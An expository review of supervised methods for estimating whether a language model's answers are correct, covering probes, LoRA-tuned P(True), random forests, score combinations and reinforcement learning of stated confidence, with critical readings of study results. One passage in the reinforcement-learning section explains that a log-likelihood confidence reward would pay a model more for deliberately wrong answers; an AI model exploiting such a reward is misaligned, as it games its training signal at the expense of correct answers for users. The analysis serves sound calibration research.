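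BaseCal also needs the base model's weights, which companies with closed models don't release, and its tests didn't include long reasoning. Zollo and colleagues tried the idea on five Qwen3 reasoning models. When the base model scored the whole response, each model's average AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Scoring only the final answer gave between 0.46 and 0.51. They suggest that the base model's probabilities don't reflect correctness because long reasoning is too unlike the text it trained on. Agreement among 100 samples had an AUROC above 0.80 for all five models.

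## How a supervised estimator is built and why it should win

A supervised estimator learns from graded answers and then predicts the grade of a new one.

### The target and the pipeline

The target is *g*(*x*, *y*), the expected grade of answer *y* to question *x*. To learn it, Liu and colleagues turn each graded answer into a pair (*v*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ), where *v*ᵢ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the question and the answer, and *z*ᵢ is the grade. They then use ordinary regression to find a function that predicts *z* from *v*.

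If every grade is 0 or 1, the prediction is the probability that the answer is correct. If grades can fall in between, a prediction of 0.6 could mean either a 60% chance of a perfect answer or near certainty of a mediocre one.

An estimator can also rank different answers to one question. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to name a musical given two of its songs. Their estimator scored the right answer, *How to Succeed in Business Without Really Trying*, higher than the model's wrong answer, *The Pajama Game*, though both scores were low (0.33 and 0.14).

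Building an estimator takes six steps.

1. Generate. The model answers questions that have known answers, with the same prompt and decoding settings it will have in use.
2. Grade. A person, a text-overlap formula or another model compares each answer with the key.
3. Extract features. Software runs a language model over the question and answer and records activations, token probabilities or both.
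4. Train. An algorithm adjusts the estimator to reduce the gap between predictions and grades, usually measured by negative log-likelihood or squared error.
5. Rescale. A second set of graded answers serves to fit a temperature or a similar correction.
6. Apply. For a new question, the model answers once, the software computes the same features, and the estimator returns a score.

Kapoor and colleagues graded answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing it over the more expensive GPT-4. On five exam subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from that of human graders by 8.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4 was off by 4.5 points, and checking whether the model's answer contained the reference answer was off by 16.8. These are errors in overall accuracy, where answers wrongly marked correct offset those wrongly marked incorrect, so the individual grades may be less reliable than the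 figures suggest.

Rescaling needs answers that weren't used in training. An estimator usually fits its training answers better than new ones, so a temperature fitted on them would correct too little. Liu and colleagues found that temperature and Platt scaling squeezed their scores into a narrow range, such as 0.2 to 0.6. They used histogram binning instead, which replaces each score with the fraction of graded answers with similar scores that were right. Their Brier scores after this step probably contain an error, because for one estimator on trivia they report an ECE of 0.043 but a Brier score of 0.334, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

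### Five designs

The designs differ in what the estimator reads and in how much of it training can change.

| Design | What it reads | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, often at a single token | A small classifier |
| LoRA with a correctness question | The text of the question and answer | Small matrices added to the language model |
| Random forest | Selected activations, token probabilities and entropies | A set of decision trees |
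| Classifier over existing scores | Confidence scores computed without grades | As little as one weight per score |
| Tool model | A closed model's question and answer | Any of the above, built on a second, open model |

The simplest probe is linear. If *h* is the list of activations at one token in one layer, the score is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has only 4,097 trained numbers. Kapoor and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on the last layer's activations and kept the language model frozen.

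Developers often take activations from the answer's last token, because in these models a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over the answer's tokens worked about as well. The middle layer usually did slightly better than the last layer, perhaps because the last layer specializes in predicting the next token. Adding activations from the end of the question made little difference, presumably because those at the end of the answer already reflect the question.

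LoRA changes the language model itself. A weight matrix *W* in a 7-billion-parameter model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and adds four times the product of two thin matrices, *B* with 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows, so the model computes with *W* + 4*BA*. Kapoor and colleagues used this rank of 8 and factor of 4. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*.

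Kapoor and colleagues tried two versions of LoRA fine-tuning. One adds a classifier on top of the model. The other is a trained version of P(True), in which the prompt shows a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". The score is the probability of "ii" after rescaling the two options' probabilities to sum to one.

An earlier version of the work, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-Tuning*, gives the exact loss for one graded answer:

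−log *p*θ(*C* | question, answer, correctness question) + κ · JSD(*p*₀, *p*θ).

*C* is the right label, "i" or "ii", and *p*θ is the model in training. The second term penalizes drift from the original model *p*₀. It compares the two models' next-token probabilities over the text of the reference answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = ½(*p* + *q*).

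KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. The weight κ was 1.

Across six models, the average ECE was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. (The results table labels the penalty KL, but according to the appendix it is JSD, and KL in either direction worked less well.) So the penalty mostly corrected the scale of the probabilities. Rescaling them might also have achieved part of that correction.

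Even with the penalty, training affects the answers. *Calibration-Tuning* measured the effect on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 47.0% and ECE 13.6% when the tuned model both answered and scored, compared with 49.3% and 12.1% when the original model answered and the tuned one only scored. Because the LoRA matrices are separate from the main weights, software can switch them off for answering and on for scoring without storing a second large model.

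Liu and colleagues used an older method, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts answers with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average token entropy exceeds some threshold. They began with 20 features, ten for the question and the same ten for the answer: the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of token entropy, the same four statistics for negative log probability, and the average and standard deviation of token probability. They then added 300 activations: 100 selected by a linear regression that drops weak predictors, 100 with the highest mutual information with the grades, and 100 with the strongest correlations with the grades. The forest had 150 trees, each at most eight tests deep.

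Their second version leaves out the activations, which makes it a classifier over existing scores. An even simpler one is

σ(*w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ + *b*),

where the *u*'s are any confidence scores a developer has. This is Platt scaling with several inputs. Semantic entropy or a stated percentage can be among them if the developer is willing to compute it for every new answer.

For closed models, Liu and colleagues use a separate open model, which they call a tool LLM. For example, they run a question and Llama's answer through Gemma 7B, and the random forest takes Gemma's activations and probabilities as inputs. Such an estimator can't measure the closed model's own uncertainty, because it depends on what the tool model has learned about the subject. Larger tool models gave better scores, but even estimators built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma were better at assessing Llama 2 7B's answers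 than the classifier that used Llama's own token probabilities.

### The argument for training

A trained estimator should do at least as well as any untrained score *u*, such as the average token entropy, if four things are true.

1. The features *v* include *u*, or determine it.
2. The estimator can represent the best possible function of *v*, and training finds it.
3. The grades are plentiful and accurate.
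4. The new answers come from the same distribution as the graded ones.

The best possible function is *g*\*(*v*) = E[ *z* | *v* ], the average grade of all answers with features *v*. No other function of *v* has a lower expected squared error. Any rescaling *h*(*u*) of the untrained score is also a function of *v*, because *v* determines *u*. Therefore

E[ (*z* − *g*\*(*v*))² ] ≤ E[ (*z* − *h*(*u*))² ] for every *h*.

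The left side is the estimator's expected Brier score when grades are 0 or 1. If *h*\*(*u*) = E[ *z* | *u* ] is the best rescaling of *u*, the gap between the two sides is E[ (*g*\*(*v*) − *h*\*(*u*))² ].

Suppose a model gives a token probability of 0.9 to each of 100 answers. Half are about capitals, of which 95% are correct, and half are about birthdays, of which 45% are correct. The best rescaling turns every 0.9 into 0.7, the overall accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An estimator that also uses the topic as a feature can predict 0.95 for capitals and 0.45 for birthdays, which lowers the expected Brier score to 0.1475. The difference, 0.0625, is 0.25 squared, because each prediction moved by 0.25.

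The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, implies that ranking answers by their true probability of being correct keeps the most right answers for any given share of wrong answers kept. So *g*\* also has an AUROC at least as high as *u*'s.

The argument shows only that a perfect estimator can't do worse. If *u* already contains everything the features reveal about correctness, *g*\* is a rescaled version of *u*, and extracting activations doesn't help. We should expect a gain only if we have reason to think the features contain more information about correctness than *u* does.

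Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how models learn. Suppose someone trains a classifier to predict a label *Y* from an input *X* by minimizing negative log-likelihood. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its output is *f*\*(*X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), and *Y* is then independent of *X* given *f*\*(*X*). For example, once you know the classifier's probability that a photograph shows a cat, the photograph gives no further information about the label. That is why the standard repairs for image classifiers use only the output probability.

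A language model is trained to predict the next token, not to judge whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that if a loss doesn't lead to the true probability of *Y*, there are cases where *X* contains information about *Y* that the output lacks. Activations could therefore contain information about correctness that token probabilities omit, but the proof doesn't show that they do in any particular model, or that such cases are common or important.

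The better evidence comes from an empirical comparison of three models on three free-text tasks, including translation. The forest with activations had a higher AUROC than the forest without them in all nine model-task combinations.

### Where the premises fail

Liu and colleagues claim more than this argument supports when they write that supervision "sets an upper bound for the performance of all unsupervised methods". Their own results contain a counterexample. For translations by Llama 3 8B, their classifier, which takes 20 scores as input, had an AUROC of 0.724, while average token entropy, one of those scores, had 0.729 by itself. The difference of 0.005 may well be noise, but no unsupervised score could exceed a true upper bound. In the other eight combinations, the classifier beat all four of the input scores they tested individually.

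That counterexample violates the second premise, since the average entropy was one of the available features. A forest of shallow trees approximates a smooth relationship with steps, and with a limited number of training examples it can also fit patterns in the other 19 features that don't hold on new data. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations, so it can't capture a case where a high value of one activation is a good sign only when another is low. Even a nonlinear probe can fall short if the activations are frozen, as Kapoor and colleagues found for free-text answers.

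Features that leave out the untrained score are a more common problem. In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, for example, agreement among 100 answers did much better than a probe that read the activations from one answer, which is consistent with the argument. The question and the model's fixed weights determine how often the model would give each answer, so the information is there in principle, but a small probe would have to extract from one list of activations what can otherwise be observed only over many runs. In practice, a developer who wants the estimator to be at least as good as agreement has to compute agreement and add it to the features.

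Training a probe on too few graded answers is a problem because each answer has so many activations. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can almost always fit 1,000 grades perfectly, even if the grades are random, so a perfect fit to the training answers is no evidence that the probe works. Liu and colleagues had 8,212 features per answer for Llama 3 8B, so they selected 300 activations first. Kapoor and colleagues trained on as few as 200 graded answers. They found that about 1,000 gave most of the benefit of 20,000, and that the gains became small after about 5,000. But they used LoRA on a model that could already make some sense of the correctness question, so these numbers may not apply to an estimator trained from scratch.

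Wrong grades change what the estimator learns, because it approximates the expected label and not the expected truth. Suppose a grader flips each label at random with probability ε. The best function then becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) *g*\*(*v*).

With a grader error rate of ε = 0.1, an answer that is 95% likely to be right gets a score of 0.86, and one that is 5% likely to be right gets 0.14. The ranking stays the same, but the estimator is underconfident about answers that are probably right and overconfident about answers that are probably wrong. Rescaling the scores on labels from the same grader won't reveal this. If the grader's errors depend on answer length, as they do with ROUGE-L, the ranking can change too.

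Liu and colleagues illustrate confident mistakes with an example that may be a grading error. Asked who had a number one hit in the seventies with "Billy, Don't Be a Hero", Llama 2 7B answered Paper Lace, and their estimator gave that answer a confidence of 0.83. The answer was marked wrong because the key listed Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods. But both versions reached number one, Paper Lace's in Britain and Bo Donaldson's in the United States.

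The last premise is the hardest to check before deployment. The inequality applies to an average over the training distribution, so it may not hold for new kinds of question, where the learned function can do worse than the untrained score. Updating the language model can also make the training data unrepresentative, even if users keep asking the same questions, because both the activations and the errors change.

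### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also use graded answers to train the model to write better confidence scores. The trained model can then be used without access to its activations, and readers see the score beside the answer.

In their 2022 paper on teaching models to express uncertainty in words, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence for a given question and answer, with measured accuracy as the target (as recounted in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). A single answer is either right or wrong, so a target such as 70% has to come from many graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues credit Lin's paper with the two formats that most later studies use: a True or False label, whose probability serves as the confidence, and a written percentage.

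*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how easily this kind of training can fail. The study used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that gave nearly maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 questions ten times each and set a confidence target for each question based on the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli then kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements.

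AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan's rules called for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, leaving almost every target at or near 95%, so the model could fit the data by always writing 95%.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli changed the training set to all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model wrote only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, about equally often. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those at 5% were right 22.3%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far when all the training answers were correct, so false training answers probably weren't the cause.

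The targets count correct answers and therefore need an answer key, although the title describes them as self-consistency. Using the answer key also explains why the ten samples themselves reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, far above any agreement score that doesn't use grades. The linear probe in the same study is a fairer comparison. Cacioli trained it on the same 2,000 questions and the unmodified model's activations, and it had an AUROC of 0.805 in the main configuration without changing the model's answers.

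Reinforcement learning offers another way to train stated confidence. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess costs nothing and the stated confidence doesn't matter. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier term. If the model states confidence *q*, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

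A wrong answer at 90% confidence now gets −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% gets −0.01. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

This is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A scoring rule like this one, where reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, is called proper. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

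If negative log-likelihood replaced the Brier term, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right would be *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). That is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, and 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence. A model would therefore earn more reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier term avoids this because it never exceeds 1, so the reward for being right can always outweigh it. Rewarding calibration alone would be worse, and Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods took that risk.

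They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. The table gives results on new HotpotQA questions.

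| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary reward, separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary reward, average probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Reward with the Brier term, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

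The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. The answer's token probability has the highest AUROC in the table, although Damani and colleagues say it performs poorly. Its values are poorly scaled, which could be fixed by rescaling them on the same graded answers. The separate classifier, which had as many trainable weights as a whole language model, didn't receive that probability as an input.

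Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, which cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Later studies found a larger drop in accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 56.9% with ordinary training to 54.8% with the method for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at around 400 training steps and then fell while the Brier score kept improving.

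In theory the two goals don't conflict, but the formula suggests why they might in practice. Under the ordinary reward, raising the chance of a right answer by one percentage point always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. With the Brier term and calibrated confidence, the expected reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance of a right answer, so the same improvement adds only about 0.002 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time. This weakens the incentive to get better at hard questions, though neither paper tests this explanation.

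Lee and Lee add a second stated number, *r*, for confidence in the reasoning. The reward falls in proportion to (*q* − *r*)² when the answer is right and to *r*² when it is wrong. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, and ECE improved further. But the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence for an answer with probability *p* of being right is *p*/(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)), or 40% when *p* is 50%. Pushing confidence down helps a model that is still overconfident, even if the model has not become better at recognizing its errors. Consistent with this, adding *r* lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 on question sets unlike the training data but left its AUROC at 0.54.

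Reinforcement learning can also leave a model using very few confidence values, because it can strengthen only the ones the model writes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a run on one mathematics dataset that produced only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, though a larger model didn't have this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses it by adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with targets spread across the whole range. This improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods without lowering accuracy. Damani and colleagues had less success with a supervised stage that used 500 mathematics solutions with written analyses but no target confidences. It raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. *Beyond Verbalized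 Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing written numbers with a differentiable confidence output, which can be trained directly on the scoring rule.

Lee and Lee also compared these methods with a separate estimator trained on the answers of an ordinarily trained model. On mathematics, the separate estimator had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.58 for the method of Damani and colleagues and 0.60 for Lee and Lee's own. For the newer Qwen3-8B, it matched Lee and Lee's method at 0.83, while the method of Damani and colleagues had 0.76. On the other question sets, the separate estimator dropped to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 for Qwen3-8B, and both methods that train the model to state its confidence ranked answers better.

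## Trained and untrained scores compared on matching data

A trained estimator is most likely to beat untrained scores when the new questions resemble the graded ones it was trained on. Even then, studies report different gains, largely because they compare it with different untrained scores.

### How much the ranking improves

Kapoor and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They trained estimators on about 20,000 graded questions from 16 public datasets covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and logical inference. They then tested the estimators on MMLU, without its answer options. The MMLU questions were similar in type to the training questions, but MMLU wasn't one of the 16 datasets.

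The best estimator was the LoRA version of P(True), which beat the untrained scores on both ECE and AUROC. Agreement among ten samples was fairly well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. Stated confidence ranked them about as well as the weaker trained estimators, but stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. More capable models didn't close the gap, since even the best one had a much lower AUROC with prompting alone than Llama 2 7B, the weakest fine-tuned model, had with its trained estimator. Kapoor and colleagues plot these results but don't give the averages, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

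The poor ranking from agreement is surprising, given that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that many MMLU questions ask which of several statements is true, and without the options a model can give several acceptable answers that differ in meaning. The sampling settings may also have been poor, since Kapoor and colleagues chose them arbitrarily to avoid a computationally intensive search. Stated confidence was also at a disadvantage, because the software recorded 0.5 when it couldn't find a probability in the model's reply.

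Liu and colleagues matched the data more closely, taking training and test questions from the same dataset. Their tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a supplied passage (CoQA) and French-to-English translation. The table gives AUROCs for their two random forests and for the best of six untrained scores. Four of the six are based on token probabilities, and the other two are semantic entropy and stated confidence.

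| Task | Model | Best untrained score | Forest without activations | Forest with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Gemma 7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| Trivia | Llama 2 7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| Trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
| Passages | Gemma 7B | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Passages | Llama 2 7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 |
| Passages | Llama 3 8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 |
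| Translation | Gemma 7B | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| Translation | Llama 2 7B | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 |
| Translation | Llama 3 8B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 |

The gain is very uneven. On trivia, the forest with activations beat the best untrained score by 0.124 for Llama 2 7B but by 0.021 for Llama 3 8B. Its gain averaged 0.065 over the nine rows, or 0.032 without Llama 2 7B. The forest without activations gained 0.019 on average.

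Llama 2 7B had the largest gain on all three free-text tasks, but on multiple-choice MMLU it had the smallest of the three models, at 0.021. Grading may explain part of this. MMLU answers are graded by letter, while Liu and colleagues counted an answer to a trivia or passage question as right if it scored at least 0.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words. In one of their examples, "Bo Donaldson" gets 0.67 against the reference "Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods", which matches the F1 version of the formula. That version marks correct answers wrong if they are too wordy, so if Llama 2 7B often kept writing after answering, its estimator could have gained by learning to recognize wordiness. Regrading the answers with a language-model judge would test this guess.

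*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* used a judge to grade answers from the start. Two people checked 400 of the judge's grades and agreed with 98.8% and 96.2% of them. The study covers the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each short answer, it computed 19 existing scores from token probabilities, ten extra samples, P(True) and stated confidence. It then trained four kinds of model to combine these scores: a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the ones before).

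The nine datasets cover mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers. The study merged the two code datasets, which left eight tests for each of the four models. In each test it trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

The best learned combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 tests, and the two exceptions were close (0.850 against 0.857, and 0.782 against 0.784). On the 20 short-answer tests, the average AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.819. This gain of 0.031 means that the trained score ranks about three more pairs correctly out of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The gain is almost the same as Liu's average gain without Llama 2 7B, although the models, inputs and graders all differ. The largest gain was 0.066, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the mathematics datasets.

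Individual results are noisier than they look. The Gemini models answered 93% or 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so a test set of 300 answers had only about 20 errors. The 25 splits reuse the same 1,000 answers, so averaging over them gives little information about how the results would change with new questions.

### Calibration is easier to improve

A trained estimator can be much better calibrated than an untrained score without ranking answers any better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a court hearing will take place. The model reads up to five news articles, reasons, and gives an answer of a few words with a probability.

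The researchers trained a probe on one graded answer to each of about 52,000 questions and tested it on ten answers to each of 302 other questions. The probe measured how the activations in layer 21 of 36 vary together across the prompt and the reasoning.

| Score for the forecasting model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |

The probe halved the calibration error but was no better at picking out wrong forecasts. Stated confidence was nearly right below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts given 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those given 75% came true 44% of the time.

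Since the two scores rank answers equally well, rescaling the stated confidence using the same graded answers might have worked as well as the probe. The 75% forecasts need to move below 50%, which isotonic regression could do but temperature scaling could not. A mathematics experiment by the same team supports this, because stated confidence rescaled with isotonic regression could have a lower ECE than a probe on test problems like those used for training.

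The reported ECE of 0.044 may also be slightly too low, because Sarfati and colleagues appear to have used the test questions to choose among 756 combinations of three probe types, 36 layers and seven points in the text.

A cleaner comparison used two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, with the probes chosen on separate validation questions. These probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

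The researchers meant the probes to read only the reasoning before the final answer, but that reasoning sometimes included a draft answer or a probability. With those cases removed, the AUROC gain was still a clear 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, but for GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with a 95% interval that just included zero. This check matters for the claim that confidence is readable before the model answers, but it matters less to a developer who wants to score finished answers and can let the probe read everything.

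Forecasting training may have made the first model's stated confidence reflect more of the information in its activations, which would leave a probe less to add. The forecasting tests compare the probes only with stated confidence, so they don't show whether token probabilities or agreement would have done as well.

The combinations in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* were also well calibrated. The best combination had an ECE of at most 0.06 in every test and beat all the individual scores in 29 of the 32 tests. But the combinations were trained on graded answers, while the individual scores were raw.

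| Combination | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.05 |

All three learned from the same graded answers and ranked new ones about equally well. But the study chose the average's weights only to improve ranking, and the average's outputs are far from true probabilities. The good calibration therefore came from fitting probabilities to the grades, not from combining scores. Platt scaling of one good score would probably achieve much of the same calibration.

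Liu and colleagues also claim that their estimators are better calibrated, but their figures don't clearly support this. After histogram binning, the forest with activations had a lower ECE than the best untrained score in only one of nine combinations. Its negative log-likelihood was better in eight of the nine, but its Brier score was worse in all nine. These two measures both improve with better ranking and better calibration, so they should rarely disagree this completely. The disagreement adds to the evidence of a calculation error in the Brier scores, and it makes the AUROCs the more useful part of the study.

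### What the estimator can read

Closed models often return text without token probabilities, so it matters how well a combination of scores works with fewer inputs. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* repeated its short-answer tests with restricted inputs. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 20 model-dataset pairs.

| Inputs | Best single score | Best learned combination |
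|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Text only, mostly agreement among samples | 0.758 | 0.787 |
| All 19 scores | 0.788 | 0.819 |

Combining token-probability scores beat the best single score in only 11 of 20 tests. All six scores summarize the same token probabilities, so each adds little to the others. Combining text-only scores helped in 19 of 20 tests. These scores compare samples in more varied ways, such as by exact wording, contradiction and similarity of meaning.

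The text-only combination improves on the best single score in its set by 0.029, and the full combination improves on the best in its set by 0.031. In that sense, the study is right to conclude that text-only combinations are nearly as effective as full ones. But the text-only combination performs only as well as the best single score in the full set. One important input it lacks is P(True), which needs token probabilities. On a set of mathematics problems, P(True) alone had an AUROC of 0.861 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.785 for the text-only combination.

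Small differences in these results shouldn't be taken too seriously. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best of all 19 scores, which include the text-only ones, has an AUROC of only 0.818. The restricted and full tests therefore can't have used exactly the same data.

The usefulness of token probabilities also depends on the model. On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini reasons before it answers, which may push the token probabilities of its final answer close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

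Developers who run open models can also read activations, but the evidence on using them seems to conflict. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on frozen activations beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice questions, but that good results on free-text answers required LoRA. Some, but not all, other studies had more success with frozen activations.

| Study | AUROC with frozen activations | AUROC of an untrained score |
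|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, average of nine tests | 0.819 | 0.754 (best of six) |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 (stated confidence) |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasting model | 0.756 | 0.758 (stated confidence) |
| Zollo and colleagues, reasoning models | 0.732 | 0.836 (agreement among 100 samples) |
| Damani and colleagues, ordinary reward | 0.55 | 0.72 (token probabilities) |

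Much of the conflict comes from which baseline each study uses. Zollo's probe did worse than agreement among 100 samples but better than token probabilities. A study that compares a probe only with stated confidence will therefore usually make probes look better than one that includes agreement. The result from Damani and colleagues is an exception, since the probe did worse than a score that takes almost no extra computation.

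Kapoor's result differs from Liu's for other reasons. Liu's random forest used token probabilities as well as activations, while Kapoor's probe used only activations. The difference in training data may matter more. Liu's estimator was trained and tested on the same dataset, where a simple classifier can rely on patterns peculiar to that dataset. Kapoor's was trained on 16 datasets and tested on another. The two studies are compatible if frozen activations are enough for a narrow, well-matched task but not for a broad mixture of questions.

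LoRA takes far more computation to train than a small probe. Each of Kapoor's training runs took about one to three GPU-days on cards with 48 GB of memory. When graded answers from the right source are available, it makes sense to try a probe first.

### A fair chance for the untrained scores

Untrained scores can be computed without graded answers, but choosing the best one for a task requires them. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best untrained score for Gemma 7B on trivia was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.862. On translation, its AUROC was 0.589, while average token entropy had 0.811. A developer who chose the best score on trivia and used it for translation would lose 0.222 in AUROC, more than training gained in any of the nine rows.

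Comparing a trained estimator with whichever untrained score did best on the test set gives the untrained side an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* makes this point about its own baseline. But it also reports whichever of its four combinations did best on the test set, which favours the trained side.

We can remove that second advantage by using logistic regression in every test. With results rounded to two decimal places, logistic regression beats the best single score in 25 of the 32 tests, ties in five and loses in two. The single score was chosen with hindsight, so the advantage of training is real, but it is less consistent than 30 out of 32.

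The study also argues that anyone with enough graded answers to find the best single score has enough to train a combination of scores. Small-sample statistics support this. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two scores on the same answers is more precise, but a true difference of 0.02 would still be hard to detect. Logistic regression doesn't require choosing one score, since it can give similar weights to scores that perform about equally well.

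Graded answers can improve an untrained score in more than one way, and few comparisons use them all. Kapoor and colleagues used held-out grades to fit temperatures for the untrained scores, which makes their calibration results fairer than most. But they tested P(True) with no graded examples in the prompt, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that twenty such examples greatly improved its calibration. Testing P(True) with those twenty examples would have shown how much of LoRA's advantage a developer could get without training.

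### How many graded answers are enough

The studies recommend or use very different numbers of graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues recommend about 1,000, while Zollo and colleagues trained their probe on 200. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* reports gains with as few as 100, and the simplest combinations often stopped improving at 100 to 200. It cites work by Bakman and colleagues (2025), who found that with 100 graded answers, a linear combination of scores beat the best single score.

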